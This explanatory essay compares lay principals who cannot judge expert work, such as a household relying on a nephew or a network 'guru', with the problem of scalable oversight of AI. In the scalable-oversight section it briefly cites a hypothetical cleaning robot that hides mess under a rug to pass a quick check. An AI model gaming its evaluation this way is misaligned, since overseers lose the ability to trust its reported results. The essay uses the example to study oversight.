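# Oversight by People Who Cannot Evaluate the Work Their Agent Does

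## When the person in charge cannot judge the work

In economics, a principal is a person or body that wants work done and must decide whether to accept it, and an agent is whoever does the work. The principal usually has to live with the result. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Bengt Holmström's 2016 Nobel lecture, gives several examples of agents and their principals: employees and managers, lawyers and clients, doctors and patients, and chief executives and boards. The agent can also be an AI system, such as a program that writes code on request. Oversight is what the principal does to find out whether the work is good enough, and to correct or refuse it if it is not.

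A lay principal lacks the expertise to tell good work from bad by inspecting it, whereas a head chef can judge a cook's sauce with little difficulty by tasting it. In *Professional as agent*, Sharma (1997) argued that a firm's relationship with professionals it hires for knowledge-intensive tasks differs intrinsically from the one between an owner and a manager.

### An invented household and its router

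In a hypothetical household, a woman asks her nephew, who is good with computers, to set up a new router, the box that connects the home's devices to the internet. He plugs it in, names the network, picks a password and tells her that he has updated the software and that everything is secure. Everyone in the house can see that the Wi-Fi works in every room. But he has left remote access switched on, so anyone on the internet can reach the router's login page and try passwords. The software is also two years out of date and lacks fixes for flaws that attackers know about, because he pressed the update button but didn't notice that the download failed. Nobody in the house can see either problem or would know where to look.

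The nephew is what the communication scholar Maria Bakardjieva calls a "warm expert", a friend or relative who knows both the technology and the person he is helping. He means well, but his aunt cannot tell three things about what he did.

She cannot tell what work the router needed. She has never heard of remote access, so she could not have asked him to turn it off. If he had told her to buy a separate security device, she could not have said whether it was worth the money. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, treat this ignorance of one's own needs as the key feature of markets for expert services. In their example, a car needs only an adjustment to the motor. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine instead, the car runs and the owner notices no difference.

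She also cannot tell whether he did the work well. A car owner can partly check a repair by listening for whether the noise is gone. Security offers no such check, because a badly protected router that nobody has attacked behaves just like a well protected one. Even a bad outcome may not show that the work was bad. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a wisdom tooth that hurts although it was in perfect condition at the last dental checkup, so the pain does not prove that the dentist neglected anything. Similarly, if someone empties the aunt's bank account next spring, the router may have had nothing to do with it.

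She also cannot tell whether he did the work he reported. He said he had updated the software, and he believed it. Car owners traditionally guard against false reports by asking the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. But Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, a survey of experiments, point out that a garage can hand over a part from another car. The aunt could similarly ask for a screenshot of the router's version number, but she would have to know which version is current.

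### Lack of time and unseen effort

An engineer who looks after four thousand office routers also leaves most of them unchecked, but only because there are too many. She can judge any router she opens, so she can learn something about the rest by properly inspecting fifty chosen at random. The aunt has a free weekend to check her one router, but she can't judge its settings. More time would help her only if she spent it learning about networks.

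AI companies now face the engineer's difficulty on a large scale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", though he could presumably read it. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand.

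The two shortages can be related, though, because an expert who stops reading the work for lack of time may gradually lose expertise. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library, in which using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code.

Unseen effort is a separate problem. Much of principal-agent economics concerns a principal who cannot watch the agent but can observe the result. Holmström's example in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) is a machine repairman. The owner does not see how hard the repairman tries but can measure the time until the next breakdown, which is longer on average when the repairman puts in more effort.

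In a simple version of the model, the result is x = e + ε, where e is the agent's effort, either high or low, and ε is luck. The owner can calculate the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed result under high effort divided by its probability under low effort. A ratio above 1 is evidence of high effort, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. Holmström shows that the best contract pays a bonus in the first case and imposes a penalty in the second, and that both grow with the strength of the evidence. A further signal is worth having only if it adds information about what the agent did.

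The aunt can also see a result, which is that the Wi-Fi works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it works after 99 in 100 careful installations and 98 in 100 careless ones. The ratio is 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, so she can learn almost nothing from the working Wi-Fi about how careful her nephew was. A more basic problem is that she doesn't know how likely each result is under each level of effort, whereas Holmström's model assumes that principal and agent agree on this. A printout of the router's settings would be a strong signal to an engineer, but the aunt might not know whether it counted for her nephew or against him.

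Economists have studied harder cases in which the principal cannot directly observe either effort or outcome. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of paying a surgeon. The aunt's situation is more like that of the surgeon's patient than that of the machine's owner.

### Credence goods

Economists also sort goods by when the buyer can learn their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before paying, but learns the quality of an experience good, such as wine, only after buying or consuming it. Phillip Nelson drew this distinction in 1970. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives repairs, medical treatment, software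 and a taxi ride in an unknown city as prime examples.

The literature uses the term in two senses, and Dulleck and colleagues trace both to Darby and Karni. In one, buyers do not know what they need but notice how well what they get serves them, as with a car repair. In the other, buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, as with organic food or tuna from dolphin-friendly boats. The router has elements of both. The aunt did not know what it needed, and she can observe part of the benefit (the Wi-Fi) but not the rest (the security).

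Whether something is a credence good depends on the buyer as well as the good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that a patient with medical training may have no credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The study is only suggestive, since physicians' families may be healthier or warier of surgery.

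Buyers of credence goods face three kinds of bad deal, and a car repair can illustrate each:

- Overtreatment: the mechanic replaces more parts than the car needs and charges for them.
- Undertreatment: the mechanic does too little, and the owner gets a bill and a car that still does not run properly.
- Overcharging: the mechanic bills for a new filter but never changed the old one.

Some invented prices show how these relate. Suppose a minor repair costs the garage €50 and sells for €100, while a major one costs €200 and sells for €300. If a car needs the minor repair, an honest garage earns €50. A garage that does the major repair instead earns €100 and wastes €150 of labor and parts. One that does the minor repair but bills for the major one earns €250. A garage that cares only about money will therefore overcharge if it can, and will overtreat only if the customer can check which repair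 it did. Dulleck and Kerschbamer draw the same conclusion from their general model. Undertreatment is also profitable when the car needs the major repair, because the garage can do the minor one, bill for the major one and again earn €250.

Theory offers two remedies. Under liability, the seller must provide work that solves the problem, which rules out undertreatment. Under verifiability, the customer can confirm what the seller did, though not whether it was necessary, which rules out overcharging. In theory, either should be enough if prices also remove the seller's remaining incentive to cheat. In the example, cutting the price of the major repair to €250 would leave the garage the same €50 on both jobs, so if the customer could verify the work, the garage would gain nothing by choosing the wrong one. Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory market with 936 participants.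 They found that liability was crucial to the market's efficiency, while verifiability had at best a minor effect.

That result is discouraging for the aunt, because liability works only if someone can show that the work failed. Showing this is hard even with cars, which can break down for unrelated reasons a few weeks after a sound repair. If an intruder uses her router quietly, she may never notice a failure to complain about.

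A field experiment with taxis in Athens gives some evidence that agents' behaviour depends on what the customer does not know. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that they and their colleagues sent passengers on 348 rides in groups of three, with each group going to the same destination at almost the same time. One passenger behaved like a local, another said in Greek that he did not know the city, and the third said so in English. Drivers took longer detours with both kinds of stranger, about 5% of the distance on average, with no significant difference between the two. But they overcharged on 23% of rides with foreigners, compared with 6% with Greek speakers. Fares are the same throughout Greece, so drivers could expect a Greek stranger to know the tariff but not a foreigner. They may also have thought a foreigner less likely to complain, so ignorance of the tariff need not explain the whole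 gap. Even so, 77% of foreigners paid the correct fare to a driver they would probably never meet again.

Most of this theory is about sellers who cheat, as some repair shops do, but the nephew was not cheating. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) identifies weak diagnostic ability as a second source of bad service, which theorists usually leave out, and notes that many customers cannot adequately judge the work afterwards. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set differences in ability aside as less specific to credence goods. For a household that relies on a relative, ability may be most of the problem. The nephew undertreated the router unintentionally and gained nothing by it. It is hard to see how better incentives would have helped, since he did not think to check the setting.

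### Scalable oversight

AI researchers began with the shortage of time. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used "scalable oversight" for the problem of training a system when its designers can evaluate its work properly but cannot do so often. Their example is an office-cleaning robot, which should be judged by how happy the user would be after "a few hours looking at the result in detail". Nobody can spend those hours on every training run, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under a rug passes that check. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones, and having the system learn when the quick ones are a reliable guide. The user in this example is competent and would find the mess if given the hours.

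Human judgment now enters the training of language models mainly through people's ratings of model answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers ask people which of a model's answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues expected future methods to build on this one, and they shifted the focus of the definition from time to expertise. They define scalable oversight as supervising AI that may be better than its human supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. The supervision may consist of labels, reward signals or critiques, and it has to keep working as models reach and surpass broadly human-level performance. A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), includes both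 the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. More recent definitions mostly follow Bowman and colleagues. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) refers to models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) refers to systems that may be more capable than a human or other weak evaluator.

Under the newer definition, supervisors ordinarily lack the relevant expertise. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) states that humans, by definition, struggle to evaluate performance on the tasks that call for scalable oversight. Hiring a better-qualified supervisor helps only until the model surpasses that person too. Bowman and colleagues therefore favor "sandwiching" experiments, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they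 do. They expect everyone to end up in the non-experts' position, with a capable but untrustworthy system and no straightforward way to be certain of any decision.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe a potential "dependency trap" in *Confirmation bias*. People would most like AI to extend their abilities where expert human judgment is unreliable or scarce, but they need human judgment to be confident that the AI is reliable there.

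The aunt is better off than that in one respect, because a network engineer could find both faults in her router in ten minutes. She lacks access to someone who can read the work, and a reason to call them. Once a system outperforms every specialist, no such engineer exists. What researchers have learned from households and repair shops should therefore apply most directly to AI work that some human expert could still check but the person accepting it cannot, such as website code delivered to the owner of a small shop.

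## How households run networks that most members do not understand

A home network consists of the modem and router that connect a household to the internet, the devices that share the connection, such as computers and televisions, and the settings that make them work together. Unlike offices, which pay staff to look after this equipment, households look after it themselves or find someone who will. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how households manage this, and several have compared the person who runs the network with the people who only use it.

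### From HomeNet to the home visits

Some of the earliest evidence comes from HomeNet, a field trial that Carnegie Mellon University ran in Pittsburgh. *Usability, Help Desk Calls, and Residential Internet Usage* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 1997) describes the first 48 families, all with teenagers. The researchers gave each family a computer with a modem, a dedicated telephone line, about three hours of training and the number of a help desk staffed by college students. Over 70% of the households still called for help. *Troubles With the Internet* (2000), a later report on 93 families, found that 89% needed the help desk in their first year. Usually only the most technically involved member of a family called. This "family guru" was often a teenager.

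The calls were a poor guide to who was struggling. People who called more also used the internet more, with a correlation of 0.35 over a year, because the callers were mainly enthusiasts and people with a particular task to finish. The researchers had expected people with problems to call more and use the internet less. Kiesler and colleagues found many problems in home interviews that nobody had reported. People who described more difficulty in private questionnaires used the internet slightly less, but that correlation (−0.11) was too weak to rule out chance. A guru who waits for complaints may therefore hear least from the relatives who have given up.

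By the 2000s many homes had several computers sharing a connection, and researchers began to visit them. *The Work to Make a Home Network Work* (Grinter, Edwards and colleagues, 2005) studied seven San Francisco couples with advanced equipment. Each person sketched the network separately, and then the couple gave the researchers a tour of the house. Marshini Chetty and colleagues used the same procedure with 28 people in 11 Atlanta households. They reported in 2007 that residents keep altering their networks, much as they would a do-it-yourself project. *Making the Home Network at Home* (Tolmie, Crabtree and colleagues, 2007) drew on four months of visits to three British households. *More Than Meets the Eye* (Poole, Chetty and colleagues, 2008) analyzed the sketches that 40 people in 18 homes had made during the two American studies. *The Ins and Outs of Home Networking* (Grinter, Edwards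 and colleagues, 2009) combined the American and British work. It reports 22 households, including eight in San Francisco, although the 2005 paper reports seven there.

These five publications describe largely the same 22 households, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The households were also unusual in that every San Francisco and British one included someone with computing training or experience, and the American participants had above-average incomes. Even so, all 22 found it hard to keep their networks working. Less technical families might do worse, though they might also have simpler networks with less to go wrong.

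### How one person comes to hold the knowledge

Home networks need an administrator partly because of how engineers designed the internet. *Home Networking and HCI* (Shehan and Edwards, 2007) contrasts the internet with the wired telephone system, which kept the complicated equipment inside the phone company's network so that a customer could plug in a phone and make a call. The internet's designers kept the core simple and left the complicated work to the devices at the edges. This lets people invent new applications without changing the core, but someone has to configure each device correctly. The early users were experts who could do that, and most householders are not.

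Poole and colleagues sorted the 40 people who drew sketches into three roles:

- Gurus took responsibility for setting up, maintaining and fixing the network. There were 19.
- Assisters helped with this work but did not lead it. There were nine.
- Consumers used the network and did none of the work. There were 12.

Thirteen of the 18 homes had exactly one guru, three had two, and two had none. The guru is an agent for the rest of the household, the consumers, who are lay principals. Unlike a mechanic fixing a customer's car, the guru has to use the network too, and so has little reason to do bad work on purpose.

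The most skilled member of a household usually runs its network. In San Francisco, this was the person with a computer science degree or years of experience as a systems administrator, and most couples accepted the arrangement. Running the network then widens the difference in skill. One person told Grinter and colleagues that they had the skills to share the work but had taken no part in the original setup or later changes. By the time of the visit, they no longer understood the network well enough to fix it.

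Gurus who try not to disturb their households may leave the other members understanding the network even less. One British householder planned to install a new media computer on a weekend when the other resident would be away, because the job meant switching off the television and moving things around the living room. Several other administrators also waited until the house was empty. Waiting avoids disrupting the others, but it also means they don't see the work or have a chance to learn it.

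The gurus in San Francisco all resented the time their role took, and almost all could recall a job, such as getting a printer to work over the network, that had used up days of their free time. Looking after individual computers caused more friction than looking after the shared equipment. People thought of a computer as belonging to someone, and that person often chose its software and arranged its files, so the guru had to repair a machine that someone else had changed.

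The arrangement fails most plainly when the guru is away. One man in San Francisco spent a week without internet access while his partner was out of town. He knew how to restart his computer and the modem, but he did not think to restart the router, which would have fixed the problem. Shehan and Edwards observe that restarting everything is often the only repair strategy householders understand, and this man did not know which devices that included. In one of the British homes, the guru's wife would phone him at work to say that the machine was broken and she didn't know what was going on, and the two would try to sort it out from a distance.

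Much of this equipment is now obsolete, and many newer routers install their own updates, but households are still divided between the person who sets things up and everyone else. Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, distinguish "pilot" users, who introduce new functions to a smart home, from "passenger" users, who do not. They point out that whoever configures the devices often ends up with more control over them than the rest of the household. Youssef, Beruscha and Hornecker (2024) made a similar distinction between primary and secondary users in a study of 35 people in 16 shared smart homes. Consumers in 2005 depended on the guru for an internet connection, and passengers may now depend on the pilot for the lights and heating as well.

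### Digital housekeeping

Tolmie and colleagues call the work of setting up and maintaining a home's network and devices "digital housekeeping". It includes deciding where to put a router, making backups, installing upgrades, managing passwords and accounts, sorting photographs and clearing full disks. Like other housework, it has to fit around meals, homework and bedtimes. One householder said that his family had come to see it as a chore rather than "messing about on the computer".

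Some of these tasks recur, such as backups and security updates, while others arise when something breaks. Nobody asks why a parent has stopped washing up to fix a computer that froze during the children's homework, but the others may reasonably want an explanation if the parent stops to make a backup. Repairs therefore happen at once, while preventive work waits for a quiet moment that may not come. In one home, the guru had shown his partner several ways to back up her files and was sure she never did it, though she did email copies of things to herself. He sometimes made a backup for her, but not regularly.

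The same family had installed NetNanny, a program that blocks websites unsuitable for children, but it blocked harmless sites too. Updating the list of permitted sites was too much trouble, so a parent would switch the filter off for a while when asked. The father admitted that they would almost certainly forget to turn it back on for the rest of the session. The children noticed at once when the filter was too strict and complained, but nobody had a reason to mention that it was off.

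Housekeeping also takes knowledge that no outside expert has. When the family's disk filled up, the father had to choose which games to delete. He knew that everyone was playing *The Sims 2* and that removing it "would cause a riot", whereas nobody had mentioned *The Jolly Postman* for years. The rest of the family could judge this choice because a mistake would have removed something they used.

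### What the other members can see

Consumers first notice whether the services work, such as whether a page loads, the printer prints and the television has sound. They also notice disruption. Installing a print server (a device that lets several computers share a printer) may disable the printer for a while, and rearranging cables may leave everyone unable to watch television. Consumers can infer from the disruption that someone is working on the network, but they learn little about how well the work is being done.

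Household members can also see the boxes and cables, unless someone has hidden them. Grinter and colleagues found that many people had put modems, hubs and even computers in cupboards, behind family pictures or under a couch, either to be tidy or to avoid looking at the "little blinky lights". Those lights are among the few signs of a network's condition that most households have. Hiding a device also made people more likely to forget it, and so less likely to suspect it when something went wrong.

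Some gurus left records such as sticky notes, instructions and diagrams. The more elaborate diagrams showed how the devices connected, who used each computer, and where the firewalls were, which helped the guru plan changes. A consumer could learn from such a diagram that Jan's computer was on the network, but would need some training to use the rest. Paper records also go out of date whenever someone changes a setting.

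The sketches best show what each person had in mind. Gurus and some assisters tended to draw devices and the links between them. Over two-thirds of the consumers drew the rooms of the house instead, and 42% of them included furniture, such as the couch where they used a laptop. Three-quarters left out what kind of connection the devices used. Consumers also tended to merge the modem, router and cables into a single object, which one of them labeled "network dealy (maybe several dealies)". Another knew that the house had a cable modem but not where it was.

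Poole and colleagues warn against inferring too much ignorance from these drawings. In conversation, consumers often knew that there were several boxes and that some connections were wireless. But they could not draw what each box did or how it depended on the others, which a person needs to know to trace a fault. Even the experts (gurus and assisters) left out a core device, such as the router, in 37% of their drawings. The participants had little time and a stranger in the house, so they may simply have forgotten some of what they left out.

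### Faults that show and faults that do not

People usually notice a network only when it fails or someone changes it. Even then, what they notice may be far from the cause, as these cases from Pittsburgh and San Francisco show.

| What people noticed | What had caused it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Email froze | Nobody had installed the modem | Kiesler and colleagues |
| The computer kept dialing a supermarket | The login script contained a typing error | Kiesler and colleagues |
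| A user could not log in | Caps Lock was on, and the password did not show on the screen | Kiesler and colleagues |
| The internet connection kept dropping | Too much equipment on an old electrical circuit had weakened the modem's power supply | Grinter and colleagues |

The household with the electrical problem first called the telephone company to ask about a faulty line. It then worked through a list of possible causes inside the house, and found the real one only after deciding to move a computer to another room. At least one person in the home knew a lot about networking.

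These faults at least prompted someone to look. A missing backup has no effect until a disk fails, and the owner may never see any effect of weak security. In almost every home in the 2009 synthesis, at least one person knew that common wireless protection, such as the early encryption standard WEP, was insecure. They used it anyway because better systems were too difficult to set up. The gurus may have been right to accept this, but the consumers could not have discovered the compromise by using the network.

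Outsiders sometimes knew more about a household's security than its members did. A few participants admitted to Grinter and colleagues that they had looked into their neighbors' unprotected networks, identified the devices and opened files. They felt some duty to warn the neighbors but also liked having a spare connection for when their own was down. The neighbors' internet presumably kept working as usual, as the aunt's Wi-Fi did with remote access switched on.

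These studies do not show how common such problems were. The researchers observed how people coordinated, divided the work and asked for help, but did not check whether the work was correct, for example by testing security settings against a standard or trying to restore a backup. Poole and colleagues explain that learning every service and setting on every machine in a home may be impossible without extreme disruption. A household that trusted a careless guru could therefore look the same in this research as one that trusted a competent guru, as long as both could get online.

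### Describing a fault to someone who is not there

A household whose guru is away or out of ideas can ask a friend or relative elsewhere, or telephone a company. *The Home Network as a Socio-Technical System* (Poole, Edwards and Jarvis, 2009) analyzes recordings of 21 support calls to a maker of home network equipment, all from people having trouble adding a wireless router. The calls lasted between 8 and 98 minutes. Only three ended with the router working and all the caller's devices connected, and another five solved part of the problem. The firm chose the recordings, and people tend to call only after failing on their own, so three in 21 is not a fair estimate of how often telephone support succeeds, and the recordings are more useful for showing how the conversations went wrong.

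The technician understood routers but could not see the house, and had to rely on a caller who did not know which parts of it mattered. In one call a customer referred to "the blue cord". The technician could not know which cable she meant, but agreed that it was correct and went on to the next step. A little later the technician used "Internet" to mean a socket on the router, and the customer took it to mean the internet itself. In another call, the technician took several minutes to discover that the caller had connected to a neighbor's wireless network and had not set up the new router.

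Callers also left out facts they did not know were relevant. Firewalls and virus scanners were interfering with some of the networks, but their owners often did not think to mention having them. Poole and colleagues wrote that callers "can only see symptoms of problems". This limits how far a lay principal can make up for a weak agent by consulting a better one, since the second agent may have to rely on the principal's description of the first one's work.

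The physical layout of the house also made instructions hard to follow. One caller had a router upstairs and a desktop computer downstairs that was too heavy to move, and the instructions required a cable between them. Another lost phone reception in the room where the laptop was. Screen sharing would have cleared up some of the confusion, but it needs a working connection and gives a stranger access to the household's machines.

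Visiting technicians can see the equipment, but they do not know how the household uses it. Satellite installers in San Francisco commonly assumed that the television produced the sound, when in these homes a separate receiver did. They would not leave until the dish worked with the television, and they disabled the receiver in the process. Some householders let the installer finish, then took everything apart and rebuilt it to suit their own network. They could do this because someone at home understood the equipment. A household without such a person would have noticed that the sound was wrong but would have had to call the installer back.

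### Making the network "visible and accountable"

Grinter and colleagues concluded in 2009 that designers should make home networks "visible and accountable" to household members. The British researchers took their approach from ethnomethodology, the study of the everyday methods by which people make sense of what they and others are doing. In that tradition, "accountable" means that people can see what is going on, describe it and give reasons for it, not that someone takes the blame. A kitchen sink is accountable in this sense because anyone can see the dirty dishes and ask whose turn it is, whereas an overdue security update isn't visible in the same way.

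Tolmie and colleagues wanted designers to make the network "inspectable" and proposed management software that would show the devices, services, user accounts, applications and traffic in terms that an ordinary member of the household could follow. With it, a person whose partner was out of town could at least see that the house had a router and that it was not responding.

Judging the quality of the work is harder. In San Francisco, people could open each other's photo collections but could not understand how the owner had arranged them. Grinter and colleagues concluded that being able to see something does not guarantee understanding it. A screen that read "remote access: on" would help the aunt only if she knew the setting was unsafe.

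Designers also have to choose how to picture the network. Consumers think of it in terms of rooms, so a floor plan would suit them, but Poole and colleagues point out that it hides the links between devices that matter in tracing a fault. A diagram of the links would show these but wouldn't match how consumers think of the network. With enough detail about traffic to help with repairs, either picture could also let members of a household see what the others were doing online.

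## Warm experts: trusting the helper instead of checking the work

The aunt in the invented household asked her nephew to set up her router because he was family and seemed good with computers. She did not test what he knew about routers first. She could not judge the work, so she relied on her judgment of him, whom she had known for years.

Bakardjieva introduced the term "warm expert" in her 2005 book *Internet Society* to describe how beginners got to know computers and the internet through people close to them. *Exploring heterogeneous ICT use among older adults* (Hänninen, Taipale and Luostari, 2021) quotes her definition of a warm expert as someone who "mediates between the technological universal and the concrete situation, needs and background" of a novice, and who has a close personal relationship with that novice. The nephew applies general knowledge of how routers work to his aunt's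 hallway, her old laptop and what she wants to do online.

A cold expert is a professional helper with no personal tie to the user, such as a technician on a support line. Hänninen and colleagues report that beginners typically preferred warm experts because these helpers knew them well, were easy to reach and could motivate them to try something new. By definition, a warm expert knows more than the user, but there is no minimum level of knowledge, so a nephew who knows only a little about routers qualifies if his aunt knows less.

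### Who helps, and with what

In Sweden the warm expert is usually a child or grandchild. *Warm experts for elderly users* (Olsson and Viscovi, 2018) draws on a national survey of 1,264 people and interviews with 18 people aged 65 or over. The relatives took part in nearly every stage, including noticing that a device would be useful, buying and installing it, choosing apps and fixing faults. Most older Swedes had been online for more than a decade, but even experienced users needed help.

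To study families in Finland, Hänninen and colleagues had 22 university students, most of whom acted as warm experts at home, observe and interview 111 relatives between December 2014 and March 2015, 24 of them over 75. The older relatives varied widely in how much they did for themselves. One grandmother of 85 called her daughter on Skype every day and emailed a neighbor to check that all was well. Others used a device only together with a relative. The most dependent relied on "proxy use", in which the warm expert does the task for the older person. One grandfather of 85 had been keen on computers until they changed too much for him to follow. By the time of the study, one grandson was paying his bills online and another, an engineer, had bought him a computer.

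Proxy use leaves the principal with very little to inspect. The grandfather, for example, might see only that his electricity was still on. The students' reports don't establish how he felt about this, because the researchers didn't hear from the older relatives directly. Hänninen and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may overemphasize the helpers' views.

*Family matters*, by Martinez, Olsson and Viscovi (2025), reports interviews with 22 people aged 70 to 94, followed by a survey of a representative sample of 1,610 Swedes aged 65 to 90. Respondents said how often others helped them learn to use digital media and how good the help was. Their children did most of the helping. Respondents who saw their families more often reported more frequent help and rated it more highly, while age, income and education were unrelated to the ratings. The survey measured perceived quality, though.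 Frequent visits may make the help better, for instance by leaving time for practice, but people may also rate help more kindly when it comes from a child they see every week.

Researchers have also begun to study the drawbacks. Korpela (2024), in *Investigating the multifaceted role of warm experts*, describes helpers as both enhancing and hindering older adults' digital skills in Finland. *Warm experts among us* (2025), a critical conceptual analysis, discusses the challenges that arise when family and friends provide this support, including those that come from their relationship with the person they help.

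### Why people ask a friend before a company

Poole, Chetty and colleagues, in *Computer Help at Home* (2009), interviewed 60 American adults who had given or received informal computer help in the past year. Forty-two were mainly helpers, and 18 were mainly "seekers", the paper's term for people who ask for help. The researchers recruited participants by word of mouth and make no claim about how common such help is.

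Seekers gave cost, convenience, comfort and trust as reasons for asking people they knew. Professional help was hard to get. One seeker complained of having to "go through a thousand numbers" to reach the maker of a program, and another posted on a manufacturer's forum and never got a reply. One caller found Microsoft's telephone support "pretty helpful" but understood that only two calls were free and felt obliged to save them. People who got through often had to repeat steps they had already tried. A friend charged nothing, remembered how the equipment was set up, and knew how much the seeker could follow.

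Seekers cared a good deal about who helped them. In workplaces, people tend to ask whoever sits nearby, usually someone at their own level. But some seekers in Poole and colleagues' study saved up their questions for months until a particular person came home, such as a child away at college, even though asking the nearest competent neighbor would have been quicker.

The helpers had rarely set out to become anyone's expert. Word got around that they were good with computers, or they chose a technical subject at college and relatives assumed they could fix things. One said his classmates joked about parents who thought their children were getting a "degree in tech support". Many had enjoyed the work at first because they learned from it. As the problems became routine and their free time shrank, they kept going mainly out of obligation. One said the work "mostly sucks" and gave him no satisfaction,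 but that it was part of a much bigger relationship with his parents.

### How helpers ration their help

Poole and colleagues summarized the helpers' choices in two ethnographic decision models, which are flowcharts built from people's own accounts of what they did. Such models are meant to predict 85–90% of a group's decisions. The researchers refined both models as they went through the interviews, so the models probably fit these helpers better than they would fit others.

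The first model covers how helpers decide whether to help. They would help anyone in their social network in an emergency. Otherwise, they were more likely to agree if the job looked quick, if they were close to the person, or if they stood to gain something, such as an interesting problem or respect. A helper in high school hid his knowledge from the librarian because he expected her to ask for 20 minutes of help with bookmarking a page, and he pretended not to know when she did ask about such things.

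The second model covers how to help, which depended most on how accountable the helper felt to the person asking. People on the edge of the helper's social network got advice from a distance and perhaps a list of companies to call. Friends got a longer phone call. Close family also got visits, often at holidays, when helpers removed spyware, scanned for viruses and upgraded software without waiting for something to break. One helper gave lessons to an 80-year-old uncle who had become confused while trying to order medicine online. The helper set up an account, chose a password the uncle could remember, wrote it down and showed him each step.

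Some helpers prepared for later calls by putting colored stickers on devices and cables, which would have clarified what the customer in the router call meant by "the blue cord". Others recommended equipment they owned themselves, so that they could go through the same screens while talking. Only one, whose family lived overseas, used software to see the other person's screen. Younger helpers often liked instant messaging, but it didn't work when the messages had to go through the broken computer. An older helper couldn't understand why his daughter spent half an hour typing what she could have explained by telephone in five minutes.

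Some warm experts could not replace professional support. A man and his father could not get a new Mac online, and Apple, the internet provider and the phone company each blamed someone else. The father plugged the computer in where the line entered the house, and then where it joined the neighborhood's line. It failed to connect at either point, so he told the phone company that the problem was theirs. He could do this without understanding the fault because anyone could see whether the Mac got online.

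### Questions that seekers do not ask

Seekers could have used a visit to learn enough to judge the next repair. Some did not care how the fix worked. Others wanted to know what had caused the problem and how to prevent it, but did not want to take up the helper's time. Some asked nothing because they thought it best to let the helper work quickly. Others asked, did not understand the answer and were reluctant to ask again. When the problem came back, they could not fix it, and the helper had to return.

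According to the second model, helpers also decided how much to explain based on whether they were in a hurry, whether the seeker seemed interested, and whether the problem was likely to recur. A seeker who keeps quiet out of politeness may therefore look uninterested and get a shorter explanation.

A few helpers held back information to protect their reputation. One would never tell people how simple a fix had been, even when it was sometimes just turning the computer off, because "they think I'm a technical genius". But milder efforts to look like an expert were common. Helpers chose problems they expected to solve, read up on them before a visit and worried about how to explain a failure. One wanted never to have to say "I don't know".

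Reading up beforehand may well improve the work, and one helper reported being "very quick" to admit not knowing something. But people seeking help could not easily tell how much a helper knew. One helper complained that people who see you know slightly more than they do "automatically assume you know all the rules". Another began charging $100 an hour to deter requests from people he barely knew. They concluded that he must be very good, and his reputation grew, although the price had nothing to do with his skill.

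### The argument for trusting the helper

These studies suggest a reasonable argument for accepting a warm expert's work without checking it. It has four premises:

1. The helper wishes the user well.
2. The helper knows what the user needs.
3. The helper will have to answer for bad work, because the relationship will last.
4. The helper is competent enough for the job.

If all of these are true, the user can expect good work even if she cannot recognize it. The helper's goodwill removes the motive to overcharge her or sell her things she does not need. Knowing her needs makes a wrong diagnosis less likely. Having to answer for the result serves some of the same purpose as liability in a repair market. But the argument fails if any premise is false, and even strong goodwill does not make up for a lack of competence.

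The interviews give good evidence of goodwill within close families, where helpers disliked the work but did it unpaid for people they cared about. The evidence weakens quickly outside that circle, since some helpers deliberately gave lower-quality help to people they did not know well. Someone who asks a friend's son for help may think she has a warm expert when he feels little obligation to her. Even a kind helper may also want to look clever or get home, and the person he is helping may never learn why he left something out.

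**Knowing what the user needs.** Taipale (2019), in *Warm Experts 2.0*, a study of families in Finland, Italy and Slovenia, argues that warm experts need intimate knowledge of their family members. Hanna, a student in the Finnish study, knew that her grandmother needed to hear instructions several times, while her grandfather learned quickly by connecting new things to what he already knew. A support line would not have known this. But this knowledge is mostly about the person, and a nephew who knew his aunt well still might not know that remote access on her router needed to be switched off.

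Chattopadhyay and Mubashshira (2026) point out in *Technology Caregiving* that helpers and users can also disagree about what help the user needs. Drawing on a review of 36 papers, they argue that helping older adults with everyday digital tasks is closer to care work than to technical support, because it is ongoing and organized around a person. They adopt Fisher and Tronto's account of care, in which the recipient's response is the only reliable sign that the care has met the need. Relying on that response works well for video calls, since a grandmother knows whether she can reach her grandchildren, but not for router security, since she would be just as pleased with an unsafe router as with a safe one.

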